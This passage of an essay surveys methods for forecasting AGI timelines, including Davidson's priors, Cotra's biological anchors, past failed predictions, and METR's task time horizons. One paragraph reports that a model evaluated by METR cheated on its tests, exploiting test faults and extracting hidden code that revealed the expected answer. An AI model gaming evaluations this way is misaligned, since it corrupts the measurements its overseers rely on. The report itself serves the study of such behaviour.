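Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* is positive if earlier discoveries make research easier, and negative if ideas get harder to find. Davidson assumes that *φ* is less than 1, because in the twentieth century exponentially growing numbers of researchers produced only a roughly constant rate of technological growth. Solving the equation shows that *A* is proportional to *R*^(1/(1 − *φ*)) once the starting level is negligible, where *R* is the total number of researcher-years so far. Each 1% increase in *R* then raises *A* by about 1/(1 − *φ*)%, whether the field is small or large.

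He must also assume that every 1% increase in *A* is equally likely to produce AGI. He admits that this isn't trivial, since one could instead assume the same of equal absolute increases. He chose percentages because he doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort required.

Davidson bases the first-trial probability on how fast a typical research field grows. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. If AI research had grown at that rate, he would want the same answer as his calendar estimate, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year. But AI research grew at about 11% a year, so each of its years counts as roughly two and a half ordinary ones. The 64 years to 2020 become 159, the 16 years to 2036 become 40, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice his calendar estimate. His range is 2% to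 15%.

Starting from the end of 2026, the same calculation gives a 5% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 2.6% when counting calendar years. On these figures, another doubling of total research effort has about a 3% chance of producing AGI, whereas Shlegeris's version gives it 50%. The chance assigned to a doubling accounts for almost all of the difference between a median wait of seven years and a small chance within a decade.

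For computation, Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount used to develop any AI system. To compare computation with research, he uses OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a fixed standard in image recognition 44-fold over seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled in the same period, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

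With that exchange rate, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if the largest training run then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Davidson averages these results with those of three models based on the brain and on evolution, and gets 15%, with a range of roughly 2% to 25%. His overall estimate is 8%. To reach it, he combines the counts by years, researchers and computation, reserves some probability for AGI being impossible, and gives less weight to any rule that implies AGI should already have arrived.

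In his cheaper scenario, the largest training run grows about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036, but at 3.6-fold a year that takes only six years. If it grows another 2,200-fold by 2036, his method gives a 6.5% chance of AGI by then. If it instead keeps growing 3.6-fold a year for another decade, the chance is 10%. The faster growth used up trials that he expected to last until 2036, but a dozen doublings had only a few per cent chance of producing AGI, so their failure hardly lowers the estimate.

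The researcher Carl Shulman, in a comment reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, argues for giving computation the most attention, because it has grown by many orders of magnitude and human labour by only a few. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, offered some evidence from chess. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with a fiftieth of the winner's computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than a thousand. Hardware mattered more by that test, but software looks far more important by the standard of 2015, because the old programs could not have reached it on any realistic machine.

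### Moravec's computer for 2010

Another kind of forecast skips the trials. It names the computation that AGI needs and works out when somebody will have it. (Turing made a similar estimate in 1950 for the programmers' labour.)

The best-known early forecast based on computation is in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a prediction of human-level AI by 2010, and notes that computers reached the predicted speed in 2008 without producing human-level AI.

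That is a little unfair to Moravec, whose date moved by decades depending on the price he had in mind. His *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998) gives the book's forecast as humanlike performance in $10,000 personal computers in forty years, or about 2028. The 2010 date was for a much more expensive machine. In an earlier magazine article, he had wanted somebody to spend billions on hardware for perhaps one humanlike machine.

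Small budgets also kept AI researchers from using the fastest computers. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec adds, as a minor reason, that McCarthy and others thought so much computing power was unnecessary.

Moravec's later estimate of the brain's computing power, 100 million MIPS, is ten times the one in *Mind Children*. But according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, computing costs had meanwhile started to fall faster, so a $1,000 machine would still reach that level by about 2030. The tenfold error in his earlier estimate had almost no effect on the date, but only because he had also underestimated how fast costs would fall.

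Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, rejects the comparison between the brain's computation and that of the first AGI. He argues that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expected AGI to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks we know as little about how the first AGI will use computation as about how the brain does, so equating the two isn't informative.

Moravec counted the computation needed to run a humanlike mind but left out the computation needed for it to learn. Modern systems need far more computation to learn than to run.

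### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation that learning would take, to forecast when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. She measured it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. She took a figure of 10^15 FLOP a second for the brain from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, and multiplied it by ten because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. That gave 10^16 FLOP a second to run such a system. Her middle estimate for training it was 10^33 FLOP, which would take a computer just fast enough to run it about three billion years.

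Cotra could not find the training requirement directly, so she used six guesses, or anchors. Three assume a neural network of brain-like size with a short, medium or long *horizon*, the time it takes to find out whether an action was good. The other three are based on a human childhood, the information in the genome, and all of evolution. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10^20 animals by 10^5 FLOP a second and by 10^16 seconds. She treated every animal as a nematode worm because nematodes are so numerous.

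The table gives her weights for the six, with the remaining 10% assigned to none of them. The last two columns are simple extrapolations from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP at two steady growth rates.

| Anchor | Training requirement in FLOP | Weight | Years from 2020 at 3.6-fold growth | Years from 2020 at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human childhood | 10^24 | 5% | 1 | under 1 |
| Network, short horizon | 10^30 | 20% | 12 | 6 |
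| Network, medium horizon | 10^33 | 30% | 17 | 9 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 17 | 9 |
| Network, long horizon | 10^36 | 15% | 23 | 12 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 31 | 17 |

Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, while better algorithms halved the computation needed every two to three years. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

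In 2026 Alexander checked how the forecast had done. He relied on a review by John Crox, who compared the forecast and a later model by Davidson with Epoch AI's data. Both forecasters had expected *effective* computation, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Real computation grew 3.6-fold a year, somewhat faster than they expected, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, compared with the roughly 1.3 times they had assumed. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

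Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress. She based it mainly on the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, and adjusted it slightly downward. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks, where easy improvements were still available, than on the old image test. She had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

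The table shows why the growth rate mattered so much. The highest anchor is 10^17 times the lowest, but at 10.7-fold annual growth that range spans less than 17 years. A thousandfold error in the medium anchor would move the date by about three years, while using a growth rate of 3.6 instead of 10.7 moves it by eight.

Alexander therefore thinks that the method was sound and one number was wrong. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disagrees, arguing that averaging several guesses works when each has some connection with the truth, and that the computation inside nematodes has none with the cost of an AI system. Alexander had anticipated this objection, answering that the extreme anchors cancel and that the medium one alone gives nearly the same date. The post compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes the Second Coming at one end and helpful aliens at the other.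 Those might cancel too, but including them would still be a reason to distrust the economist.

I find that comparison funny rather than decisive.

It doesn't refute the medium anchor, and only Yudkowsky's broader objection applies to that one. The lowest anchor has failed a test. According to the same post, GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the childhood figure, and it wasn't AGI.

The post's other objection is that training computation no longer accounts for all of the progress, because recent models also improve by using more computation while they work on a problem. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier GPT generations each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. One reply argues that adding computation per problem soon costs more than hiring people, so training will still matter most.

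Crox's corrected date of 2030 doesn't settle the dispute, because AGI has not arrived and so the date can't yet be checked. Alexander counts it in the model's favour that the date matches what many people now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a criticism that holds whether or not the date proves right. He said Cotra should have entered a range of values, rather than a single one, for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Because she used single values, her model gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as today's typical median forecast.

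### Starting again with each approach

All these counts add up work done with very different methods. In the discussion of Cotra's report, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any amount of hardware would let chatbots like ELIZA, a 1960s program that answered with canned phrases, compete with GPT-3. If not, decades of work on such programs are weak evidence about whether language models will become AGI, and the count should arguably restart with each new approach.

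For a related reason, Davidson also tries counting failures only from about 2000. A computer with roughly the power of a brain first became affordable around then, at $1 billion, so earlier failures may tell us little. This late start raises his central researcher-year estimate for 2036 only from 8% to 10%, but it raises the top of his range from 15% to 25%. A late start also explains why, among his brain-based models, the one based on evolution gives a *higher* chance of AGI by 2036 than the one based on a human lifetime, although it assumes that AGI needs far more computation. The lifetime model gave AGI even odds by 2020, so the failure to build it by then greatly lowers that model's estimate for 2036. The evolution model's estimate falls much less because its count starts so late that it includes hardly any failures.

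In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, published in October 2025, Bouchard (2025) put the chance at well under 0.1%, where AGI means a system that learns as efficiently and works as reliably as a person. Bouchard thinks that language models won't get there and that researchers will have to start over with another approach, which is extremely unlikely to go from first idea to AGI within seven years.

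Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered with the history of language models. In 2018 the approach was little more than a paper or two. Seven years later it had produced 40,000 papers and attracted hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the models could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who heard this prediction in 2018 would have called it extremely unlikely too.

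Bouchard replied, fairly, that those seven years had not produced AGI. People who expect it soon from language models mostly think it will take another two to seven years, for a total of nine to fourteen. But Byrnes was asking why seven years should be ruled out for the next approach, and he suggested starting from about even odds. He wasn't claiming that language models had become AGI, and he doesn't expect them to. Bouchard conceded that the low figure rested on intuition.

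They also disagreed about when an approach begins. Bouchard pointed to Yann LeCun, a leading critic of language models. LeCun published his own plan for human-level AI in 2022 and said in 2024 that it would take at least another decade, which makes at least twelve years in total. Bouchard also cited the 41 years between the invention of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and its breakthrough in image recognition. Byrnes thinks that people deciding when to prepare shouldn't count from the first paper, because most of them will notice a new approach only once its results are impressive. He guesses that AGI would then be zero to two years away.

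Davidson's formula shows how far apart the two positions are. For a new approach with no failures behind it, Laplace's rule gives an 88% chance of AGI within seven years, which neither Byrnes nor Bouchard believes. Davidson's 1/300 gives 2.3%, and his higher figure of 1/100 gives 6.6%. Byrnes's even odds need a first-trial probability of 1/8, the value implied by the wait between the discovery of fission and the atomic bomb. A chance of 0.1% needs about 1/7,000, which is below the lowest value Davidson thinks is easy to defend. Bouchard's claim that a new approach would probably take longer than seven years is therefore quite reasonable, but the stated confidence is much harder to justify.

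Counting effort doesn't help with a young approach, because its early growth is so fast. Growth from two papers to 40,000 in seven years is about fourfold a year, for which the formula gives a median wait of six months. Some inputs do carry over to a new approach. Byrnes argues that a successor to language models would start with far more computing power and better software than existed in 2018. Another commenter doubts how much this would help, since engineers have built many of those tools around the present approach.

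One could also treat each approach as a single trial. Astral Codex Ten mentions hand-written logical rules, the search methods behind the chess computer Deep Blue, the statistical methods that won a prize for predicting film ratings, and deep learning. If the first three have failed, Laplace's rule gives deep learning a 1 in 5 chance of producing AGI. The chance is 1 in 3 if the first three count as one approach, and 1 in 6 if language models count as a fifth approach, tried after deep learning without them failed.

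## Seventy years of predictions that AGI was near

People who distrust forecasts of AGI often point to the earlier ones. Researchers have been saying since the 1950s that AGI was about twenty years away, and it has not been built, so there seems little reason to believe the people who say it now. This argument is based on the same seventy years as Laplace's rule, but its conclusion is about the forecasters.

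The economist John Quiggin (2026) gave *The Singularity has been postponed* the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", but his reasoning in the post is different and more cautious. The Singularity is the moment when machines overtake people and change human life almost at once. Most of the post is his review of a book by Kurzweil, which he first published as *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005) and found again with the help of AI.

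Quiggin took only one part of Kurzweil's case seriously, the steady fall in the price of computing. If computers double in power every two years, they become a thousand times more powerful in twenty. People might then do much the same things with them at almost no cost, and computing would stop adding to economic growth. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, and each would start to grow at the pace of computing. The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how much more computation people buy when the price falls. Computing's share of the economy grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. In 2005 Quiggin guessed that it was slightly above one. He was "unconvinced that the Singularity is near" but wouldn't rule it out, and he thought even a small chance was worth planning for.

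Nothing in the review supports a figure of twenty years. When he reposted it at the end of November, as *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he thought it a bit more likely that AI would transform coding and mathematics but not most other fields, though he added that "no one can tell for sure". To judge the stronger claim, that the old predictions discredit the new ones, we need to look at what people predicted.

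### Turing's sixty programmers

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing predicted that within about fifty years a computer with a billion binary digits of storage could play the imitation game well. He meant that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questions.

He reached the billion by taking a low estimate of the brain's storage and assuming that the game needed only part of it. He then estimated the labour. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years could finish the job if they threw nothing away. (The sum is 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000, or about 1.1 billion.)

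By 2000, home computers had roughly the memory Turing predicted, a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes. Sixty people could certainly have typed that many digits by then, but nobody knew how to write the program. Turing wanted a faster method than writing it all by hand and suggested building a simple machine that could be taught like a child, which is closer to how engineers now make language models. Those models can meet his standard for a five-minute conversation, about a quarter of a century later than he predicted.

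Turing predicted that by 2000 a machine would be able to chat for five minutes, which is not AGI, since such a machine might be unable to do most jobs. Critics who count him among those who wrongly predicted AGI rely on this prediction. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, he said that a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance in a harder test, with no questions barred.

### Due in 1985, due in 2000

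Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do", according to *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online chronology. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles by searching through possible steps, and he expected the same methods to extend to the rest of human thought. By 1985 companies were buying expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to one narrow task, and AI researchers were still using computers that ran about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). No machine could do most office jobs, let alone all the work a person can do.

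The statistician Irving John Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, was more careful. In a 1965 paper, he called it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He meant a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity.

Good had three kinds of reasons for expecting AGI soon. Good (1962) pointed to programs that played draughts and proved elementary theorems, sometimes more elegantly than their programmers would have, and expected better programming techniques to speed up the work. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good added a theory of how groups of brain cells work together and guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry. Finally, Good thought anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could probably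 make it ultraintelligent for twice the price.

No ultraintelligent machine existed at the end of 2000, and the hardware also arrived later than Good thought it might. *Musing On AI From 1964* (Williams, 2026) reports that Good thought large computers might commonly run at a billion pulses a second by 1980. Chipmakers first offered that speed in personal computers in 2000. But Good's "more probable than not" could mean 55%, and a 55% forecast that fails is only a small error. His guess about neural circuitry has held up well.

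Simon and Good were also not typical. In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 63 people in the field when they expected human-level AI, and the median answer was fifty years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that Michie offered no choices between twenty and fifty years, so the figure is coarse. Those fifty years ended in the early 2020s, when ChatGPT appeared but AGI, by most definitions, had not yet been built. Hardly anybody quotes Michie's respondents, although they outnumber the public predictions from before 1980 by ten to one. The same page lists only six of those predictions, all for less than thirty years.

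In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, mainly from the trend in hardware, in a passage reproduced in *How's that Singularity coming along?* He acknowledged that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so he named a window to avoid a date that kept moving. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* gives that window as 2005 to 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the window has not yet closed.

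### Ninety-five predictions

A handful of famous quotations can't show what forecasters usually said. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, made from 1950 onwards, that two researchers had gathered for the institute now called MIRI. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with human-level abilities, and Armstrong turned each into a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the stated year if the forecaster gave it a 50% chance, and the median expert's answer for a survey. He left the date unchanged if the forecaster had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI.

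They then measured how far ahead each prediction placed AGI. The most common range was 16 to 25 years, which included 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). They called this weak evidence that experts prefer that range. The saying that AGI is "always twenty years away" fits about a third of the predictions, and gaps of fifty years between experts' predictions were common.

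Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths so that it can save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts gave almost the same spread of dates. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a misread spreadsheet column, and both Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons for that prediction.

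Armstrong counted the predictions again, grouping them by the forecaster's occupation. The table shows his percentages alongside median dates from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same collection. The dates are the years by which forecasters said AI was more likely than not to exist.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date in predictions since 2000 |
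|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

People who had chosen to work on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict that it was 10 to 25 years away, though the groups are small, with between 6 and 16 predictions each since 2000. AI Impacts suspects that optimists are more likely to become experts and that editors are more likely to publish optimistic predictions. Survey respondents give dates roughly a decade later than similar people do in public statements, which is consistent with these biases.

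AI Impacts also cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65, mostly by removing duplicates and survey results. The six predictions made before 1980 still gave unusually short waits for AGI. If they had come from the same distribution as the rest, the chance of all six falling below the median wait of thirty years would have been only 1.6%. The predicted wait hardly changed after 1980, and predictions from before and after 2000 look much alike.

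Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed had the same spread as the full set, and concluded that the newer predictions probably shared their faults. AI Impacts objects that failures come disproportionately from predictions with short timelines. If equal numbers of people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 had predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years, then by the end of 2010 all three batches of ten-year predictions would have failed, but only two of the twenty-year batches and one of the thirty-year batches. The failures would average about 17 years and the full set 20, even though nobody had changed method. So if the failures and the full set look alike in the real data, the older and newer forecasters must have differed somewhat.

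The habit of predicting that AGI is about twenty years away is known in the literature as "moving horizon" bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions this bias but warns that the data are limited.

It can be reasonable to keep moving the predicted date of AGI back. Suppose AGI has a known, constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year. The median wait is then always twenty years, so an honest forecaster repeats "twenty years" until it arrives. The probability of seventy years without AGI would be about 9%, low enough to suggest that the forecaster was unlucky and perhaps wrong, but not that the forecasts were foolish.

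### What a false alarm proves

Simon's forecast failed because AGI had not arrived by 1985. A forecaster who applies Laplace's rule has already counted the twenty years Simon's forecast covered among the seventy without AGI. Lowering the estimate again because such predictions failed would count the same evidence twice, since the failures add information only about the people who made the predictions.

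The failed predictions also don't show how long the remaining wait is. If somebody had announced at the end of every year since 1956 that AGI would come within twenty years, 51 of those announcements would have failed by the end of 2026 and 20 would still be open. The last eleven would prove right if AGI arrived in 2036, and all 71 would prove wrong if it arrived in 2100, but the record at the end of 2026 would be 51 failures in either case.

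False alarms do limit the evidence a new one provides. Suppose every forecaster announces that AGI will arrive within ten years when it will, and a third announce it when it won't. An announcement by a randomly chosen forecaster is then three times as likely if AGI is coming in that time as if it isn't. That raises Laplace's 12% for 2036 to 30%, and Davidson's 2.6% to 7.5%. If every forecaster always announced it, the announcements would carry no information and the two figures would not change. An announcement should lower them only if we believe forecasters become less likely to announce AGI as it gets closer.

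So the sceptic can reasonably ignore a bad forecast, but ignoring it does not change the starting probability or support a claim that AGI is far off.

Whether today's forecasts deserve the same treatment depends on how people make them. Armstrong and Sotala list conditions under which experts tend to judge well, the most important being quick feedback on earlier guesses. AGI forecasters get no such feedback until AGI arrives. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish work that needs only more labour and money from work that needs a new idea. People can often predict how long the first kind will take, but nobody knows how to predict when a new idea will come. Many forecasters who expected AI to follow from faster computers never showed that new ideas weren't needed. An early example is Turing's estimate that about sixty programmers could do the work.

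Some forecasting methods work better than expert judgement. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) cites a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and notes that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar power has been regular over long periods. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also found models superior to expert judgement. A forecast based on a measured trend is therefore a different kind of forecast from Simon's. But Vinge also used a trend, as did Moravec in his forecast for 2010. Both extrapolated the speed of computers and had to guess what speed would be enough.

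### Whether fusion is a fair comparison

Donovan (2025), a long-standing supporter of fusion energy, writes in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* that superintelligence is being sold the way fusion was. Fusion's promoters also promised a revolution that always needed one more round of investment.

The comparison with fusion starts to fail on funding. In 1976 American officials drew up several plans for a fusion reactor. They expected the most expensive plan to produce a demonstration reactor by about 1990 and the cheapest never to produce one. The early dates depended on large budgets, and the government later spent less than even the cheapest plan required. AI also had lean decades before 1990, but it has since attracted hundreds of billions of dollars. If the current forecasts fail, forecasters can't blame a lack of money.

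Fusion researchers measure progress by an agreed ratio, the energy a reaction gives off divided by the energy that goes into the fuel. The Joint European Torus in England reached about two thirds in 1997. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California reached 1.5, getting 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, although the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid. A power station needs a far higher ratio, and physicists can say roughly how much higher. But AI researchers have no agreed measure of the distance to AGI, so in this respect a forecast of AGI deserves less trust than a forecast of fusion.

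AI has one large advantage in that people will pay for a partial success. A reactor that returns a tenth of the energy put into it sells no electricity, but a program that does a tenth of a programmer's work can sell very well, and the revenue helps pay for the next one.

Quiggin's argument about demand is more relevant here than his subtitle. If people keep buying more computation as it gets cheaper, the industry can keep funding itself without reaching AGI. If they don't, he expects investors to lose most of their money and data centre construction to stop abruptly. AI would then depend on governments willing to wait for results, which would make it much more like fusion than it is now.

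### Errors in the other direction

Some predictions were too pessimistic. In a talk about his work with Sotala, Armstrong contrasted the Dartmouth organisers, who hoped to get close to AGI in a few months, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who claimed nine years later that AI had nearly reached its limit. Dreyfus was right that the methods of the day were weak, but he underestimated how much further the field would go.

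Pessimism was also common just before the recent advances. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed fellows of the field's main American association about superintelligence, which he defined as intellect surpassing people in many fields. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, 80 replied. Two thirds expected it in more than 25 years, a quarter said never, and none expected it within ten years, which seems to have been right. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which found 19 surveys going back to 1972, reports that the typical predicted dates moved later after 2016, from 2035–2050 to 2040–2070.

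A 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers gave 2059 as the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which was 37 years away. A survey the following year gave 2047, which was 24 years away, so the researchers weren't repeating a fixed number of years. But their opinion wasn't very firm, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the date changed by more than 69 years when the question asked about automating every occupation instead of every task.

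Forecasts with nearer deadlines are easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were closer, but both groups had thought the result unlikely.

The institute's later panel may have made the same mistake about harder mathematics. In 2025 a quarter of its experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. These are famous open problems, each with a million-dollar reward. Spread evenly over fifteen years, the higher forecast is about a 10% chance per year and the lower one a little over 2%. *Is This the Singularity?* recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had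 solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the list. If the proof holds up, even the optimists' forecast was too slow. Success in mathematics is weak evidence about ordinary jobs, however, because a computer can check many proofs automatically but can't check most office work.

Metaculus forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. Their median date for the first general AI system was about 2031 at the end of 2024, 2033 by June 2026, and 2030 by late October. Quiggin published "The Singularity has been postponed" the week before that last forecast.

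Armstrong and Sotala advised increasing the uncertainty in any forecast of AI, which makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. A forecaster whose probabilities form a bell curve centred on 2050, with a standard deviation of eight years, gives AGI about a 4% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. Doubling the standard deviation and ruling out the years already past raises that chance to 13%.

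## How elapsed time compares with direct measurements of progress

Laplace's rule would give the same forecast for 2036 no matter what the best AI system of 2026 could do. Direct measurements track what AI systems can do and show how fast they have improved over the last year or two. Researchers also repeat them often enough to notice within months when a trend changes. But direct measurements share one weakness with the average since 1947, which is that nobody has agreed how much progress is still needed.

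### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, produces the best-known direct measurement of AI progress. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and either time skilled people doing them or estimate how long the tasks would take those people. They also give the tasks to an AI model. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% *time horizon*. A model with a four-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, usually much faster.

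METR's figures from January 2026 put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months.

By the spring, the tasks were too short to measure the models' limits. METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned in May that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. It has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Relying partly on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra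 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. No model reached the required standard on work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer.

To use this trend to estimate the time until AGI, a forecaster has to choose the horizon that AGI would need. The table starts from 40 hours and shows three choices.

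| Horizon required | Increase from 40 hours | Wait if it doubles every 3.6 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month, 167 hours | 4-fold | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |
| A working year, 2,000 hours | 50-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| A 40-year career, 80,000 hours | 2,000-fold | 3.3 years | 6.4 years |

The longest requirement is nearly 500 times the shortest, but at the faster rate it adds less than three years to the forecast. Under Hanson's method, estimating that a subfield had covered 5% of the distance rather than 10% changed the answer by two centuries. Exponential growth makes the forecast much less sensitive to the distance, provided the growth continues.

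Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need even to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the horizon's doublings will speed up. Reaching the career-long horizon takes about 11 doublings, or 3.3 years at a steady 3.6 months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 2.1 years, and if each takes 10% more, 5.6 years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives an extreme case in which one such parameter moves the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2049. That parameter is one of 33 in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, compared with eight in METR's simpler model.

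The measurements are also getting harder to trust. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating, meaning exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method, than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR could not give a firm figure for the model's time horizon because the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

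A horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. METR used the same method on tasks where a model must look at a screen and click on things, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

### The Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, so it can track progress after any single test has become too easy. The leading score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026; roughly, "OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"), OpenAI tracks its own version and reported in November that its frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14 since late 2024.

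A point on this index has no meaning by itself, but Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb for converting it. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points a year. The second figure is very close to the rate reported from METR's November update. This agreement suggests the arithmetic is sound but adds little evidence about AGI, because both measures depend on tasks that a computer or an examiner can easily mark.

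### Whether AI now speeds up AI research

All these extrapolations assume that researchers will keep improving AI at roughly the recent rate. They could be badly wrong if AI starts to do a large share of the research.

Jones's model of research, in which technology *A* improves at the rate *δLA*^*φ*, shows what is at stake. Suppose the number of researchers stays fixed but AI multiplies their work, so that research labour *L* grows in proportion to *A*^*λ*. Then

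d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(*φ* + *λ*).

If *φ* + *λ* is below 1, the percentage rate of improvement falls over time. If it equals 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and *A* would become infinite at a finite date, so something the equation leaves out must stop it. For most of the last seventy years *λ* was about zero, so we can't tell from the record since 1956 which case applies now.

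OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work end to end under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

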